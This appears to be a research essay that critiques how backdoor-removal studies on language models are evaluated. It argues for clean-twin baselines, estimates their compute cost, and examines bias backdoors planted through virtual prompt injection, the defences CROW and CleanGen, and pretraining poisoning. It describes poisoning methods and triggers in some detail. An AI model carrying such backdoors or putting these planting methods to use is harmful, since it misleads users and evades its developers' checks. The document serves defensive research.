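None of the study's comparisons uses a model that never had the backdoors. The study measures activation shifts from the backdoored model and compares them with the shifts in a model treated directly against the trigger. That model may itself differ from a clean one. The distance also uses only the size of each shift, so two removals that move a component equally far in different directions could have a distance of zero. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the distance doesn't directly measure whether two treated models are equivalent.

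They do have a "control", which is the backdoored model after 20 steps on ordinary text with no triggers. Its ASR stayed high, so the backdoors didn't simply fade with further training. That is a useful check on the removal, but it can't supply base rates, and the base rates probably differ a great deal between the backdoors:

| Planted behaviour | What counted as success | What a clean model would probably do |
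|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | The exact sentence appears | Almost never succeed |
| French or German | A language detector identifies the output | Rarely succeed, though foreign words in the trigger might have some effect |
| Positive or negative tone | A classifier assigns that tone | Succeed fairly often, depending on the text |
| Capital or small letters | All letters in the output are of that kind | Rarely succeed for capitals, sometimes for small letters |

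The last row matters because the test generates only 25 tokens in the middle of a passage. An ordinary English continuation of that length may well contain no capital letters, and the test would count it as a successful attack. If a clean model produces such continuations 10% of the time, a treated model with an ASR of 10% has no backdoor effect left to remove.

The treated models might also differ from clean ones in how they handle the trigger words. Several are real words, such as "Strudel" and "Ikigai", and a clean model might treat three of them in mid-sentence as meaningful, whereas the treated model has learned to ignore them. Bouger and colleagues note that this could also explain part of the transfer, since all their triggers look alike and a model may learn to ignore anything of that form. In one test they gave the positive-tone backdoor a different trigger, ten owl emojis. Removing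 the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone one, although removing the positive-tone backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

One proposal is for a defender to plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. Nobody can measure the attack success rate of an unknown trigger, so researchers would have to test this on models with hidden backdoors of many forms. They would also need to apply the procedure to clean models, to see what it does when there is no attacker's backdoor to remove.

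### What a twin of one stage costs

Clean twins for the Qwen and Llama models would have been well within this study's means. The insertion stage lasted 50 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens:

50 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 210 million tokens

A clean twin starts from the same public model as the backdoored one and trains on the same text, with the original continuations restored. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10^19 operations for a model with 8 billion parameters. A single data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about seven hours. Pretraining the model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take almost 48,000 times as long, or 38 years on the same chip.

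Twenty removal steps add 84 million tokens. Ten backdoored models and ten clean ones, each with its own insertion run and one removal run, would use 5.9 billion tokens, about 6% of what Zhang and colleagues used to pretrain a single model. If the two groups separate perfectly, ten models in each can show an ε of up to 1.8, so a statistical comparison is possible with a modest amount of compute.

Such twins would also settle a question about side effects. These are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in per cent:

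| Model | Original | After backdoor insertion | After 20 more steps on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 |

Bouger and colleagues attribute the drops to continued pretraining on this particular text rather than to the backdoors, because the control has them too. But the control started as the backdoored model, with its lower scores, so it would show the drops whatever caused them. Their explanation is plausible, since the same procedure raised the Gaperon model's score by 6.7 points, which backdoors are very unlikely to have done. Training a twin for 50 steps on clean text would test it directly.

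### When the planted behaviour is an opinion

A slant in opinions is harder to compare than a fixed phrase, because the clean model's answers also express opinions. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted positive or negative bias about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI in Llama-2-7b-chat. Some attacks used trigger words, while in others the topic itself was the trigger, so any question about Biden would bring out the bias. Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1. The original chat model scored 0.13 on every topic.

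In the strongest attack, virtual prompt injection, the attacker asks GPT-4 questions about the topic with an added instruction to answer negatively, then trains the victim model on the questions and slanted answers without the instruction. Das and colleagues tested two defences against it. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a second model give to each word the suspect model is about to write, and replaces suspicious words with the second model's.

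The table shows negativity for a version of the attack in which the training answers add a slanted part to an ordinary one. Each figure is an average over four shares of poisoned data, from 5% to 100%:

| Topic | Original model | Backdoored | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Joe Biden | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

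CROW removed most of this backdoor's bias about abortion but made the model more hostile to Biden and OpenAI, so the backdoor seems only slightly weaker when averaged over topics. CROW also made some positively biased models more negative than the original. The score of one model with a positive backdoor about abortion went from 0.15 to 0.36. Das and colleagues call this over-correction, but CROW might make any model more negative. The original model's scores are the same in every table, with or without a defence, so they appear to come from the untreated model. Running CROW on that model would show how much of the change is a side effect.

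The same control would help explain why CROW lowered accuracy on MMLU, which was 46% for the original model and averaged between 23% and 41% after treatment, depending on the attack. Das and colleagues count this loss as harm that the attack does to the defender, but part of it may be an effect that CROW has on Llama-2 regardless of the attack.

A simpler explanation for CleanGen's good results is that the second model it uses, the original Llama-2-7b-chat, is also the model its answers are compared with. Each word CleanGen replaces therefore moves the answer closer to that model's output. A defender who had that clean model could use it instead of the backdoored one.

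The negativity scale can hide a positive bias. A score of 0 covers both neutral and supportive answers, and the original model already scores 0.13, so praise can lower the score only slightly. The most positive backdoored models scored 0.10. A treated model that scores 0.13 might be balanced, or it might still praise the attacker's favourite in answers that the judge rates as "not negative". A fair scale would run from hostile through neutral to admiring.

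Averages can mislead as well. A score of 0.13 could mean that every answer is mildly critical, or that 13% of answers are extremely hostile and the rest contain no criticism. The tester should compare the full distribution of scores for each topic. The test should also include neighbouring subjects, such as other politicians and rival companies, because a defence could remove the hostility to one politician by making the model flatter all politicians, and MMLU scores would not reveal this.

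A tester can leave out a trigger phrase and see how the same model behaves, but leaving out a trigger topic changes the question, so the base rate has to come from another model. The original chat model is a rough match because the backdoored models were also fine-tuned. When the poison share is 100%, removing the poisoned examples leaves no data for fine-tuning a clean model. A closer twin would be trained on the same questions with ordinary answers, which Das and colleagues already had because they used them to construct their attacks.

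### Which stages can have a twin today

| Where the poison entered | What a clean twin takes | Who can build it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or preference training | That stage and any later ones, from the same starting model | Most research groups, and customers of fine-tuning services |
| Continued pretraining | Hours to days of training, plus the later stages | Research groups with the starting model and the data |
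| Late in pretraining | Training from the last clean checkpoint onwards | The developer, or anyone if the checkpoints and data are public |
| Throughout pretraining, up to about 13 billion parameters | A second full pretraining run | A few well-funded groups |
| Throughout pretraining, at the largest scale | A second full pretraining run, plus all later training | Practically nobody |

A clean twin made by rerunning only a late training stage inherits any backdoor in the starting model, so comparing against it shows only whether the poison from that stage is gone. A match then means "indistinguishable from the model we started with", which is useful only if there is good reason to trust that model.

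If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the pretraining data, the first one appears, on average, 0.4% of the way through, so starting from a clean checkpoint saves almost no compute. A developer could accept a later checkpoint that was trained on some of the poison but has no working backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, and a model with 250 in its training data would have been trained on about 100 of them after 40% of its training. Continuing from that point on clean data would save 40% of the compute, but the resulting twin might still relearn the backdoor unusually fast.

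Later training makes a pretraining twin even more expensive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text can plant an action that a model carries out only after its developer has trained it to work as an agent, using tools in a real environment. The twin then needs the same agent training, and the comparison has to cover the agents' actions as well as their text.

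For the largest models, the realistic option is to plant the same poison in models small enough to train clean twins for, and test the removal method there. The attack may carry over reasonably well, because the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor barely changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But a removal method that makes a small model match its clean twin could still leave a working backdoor in a large one, since backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training best in the largest models.
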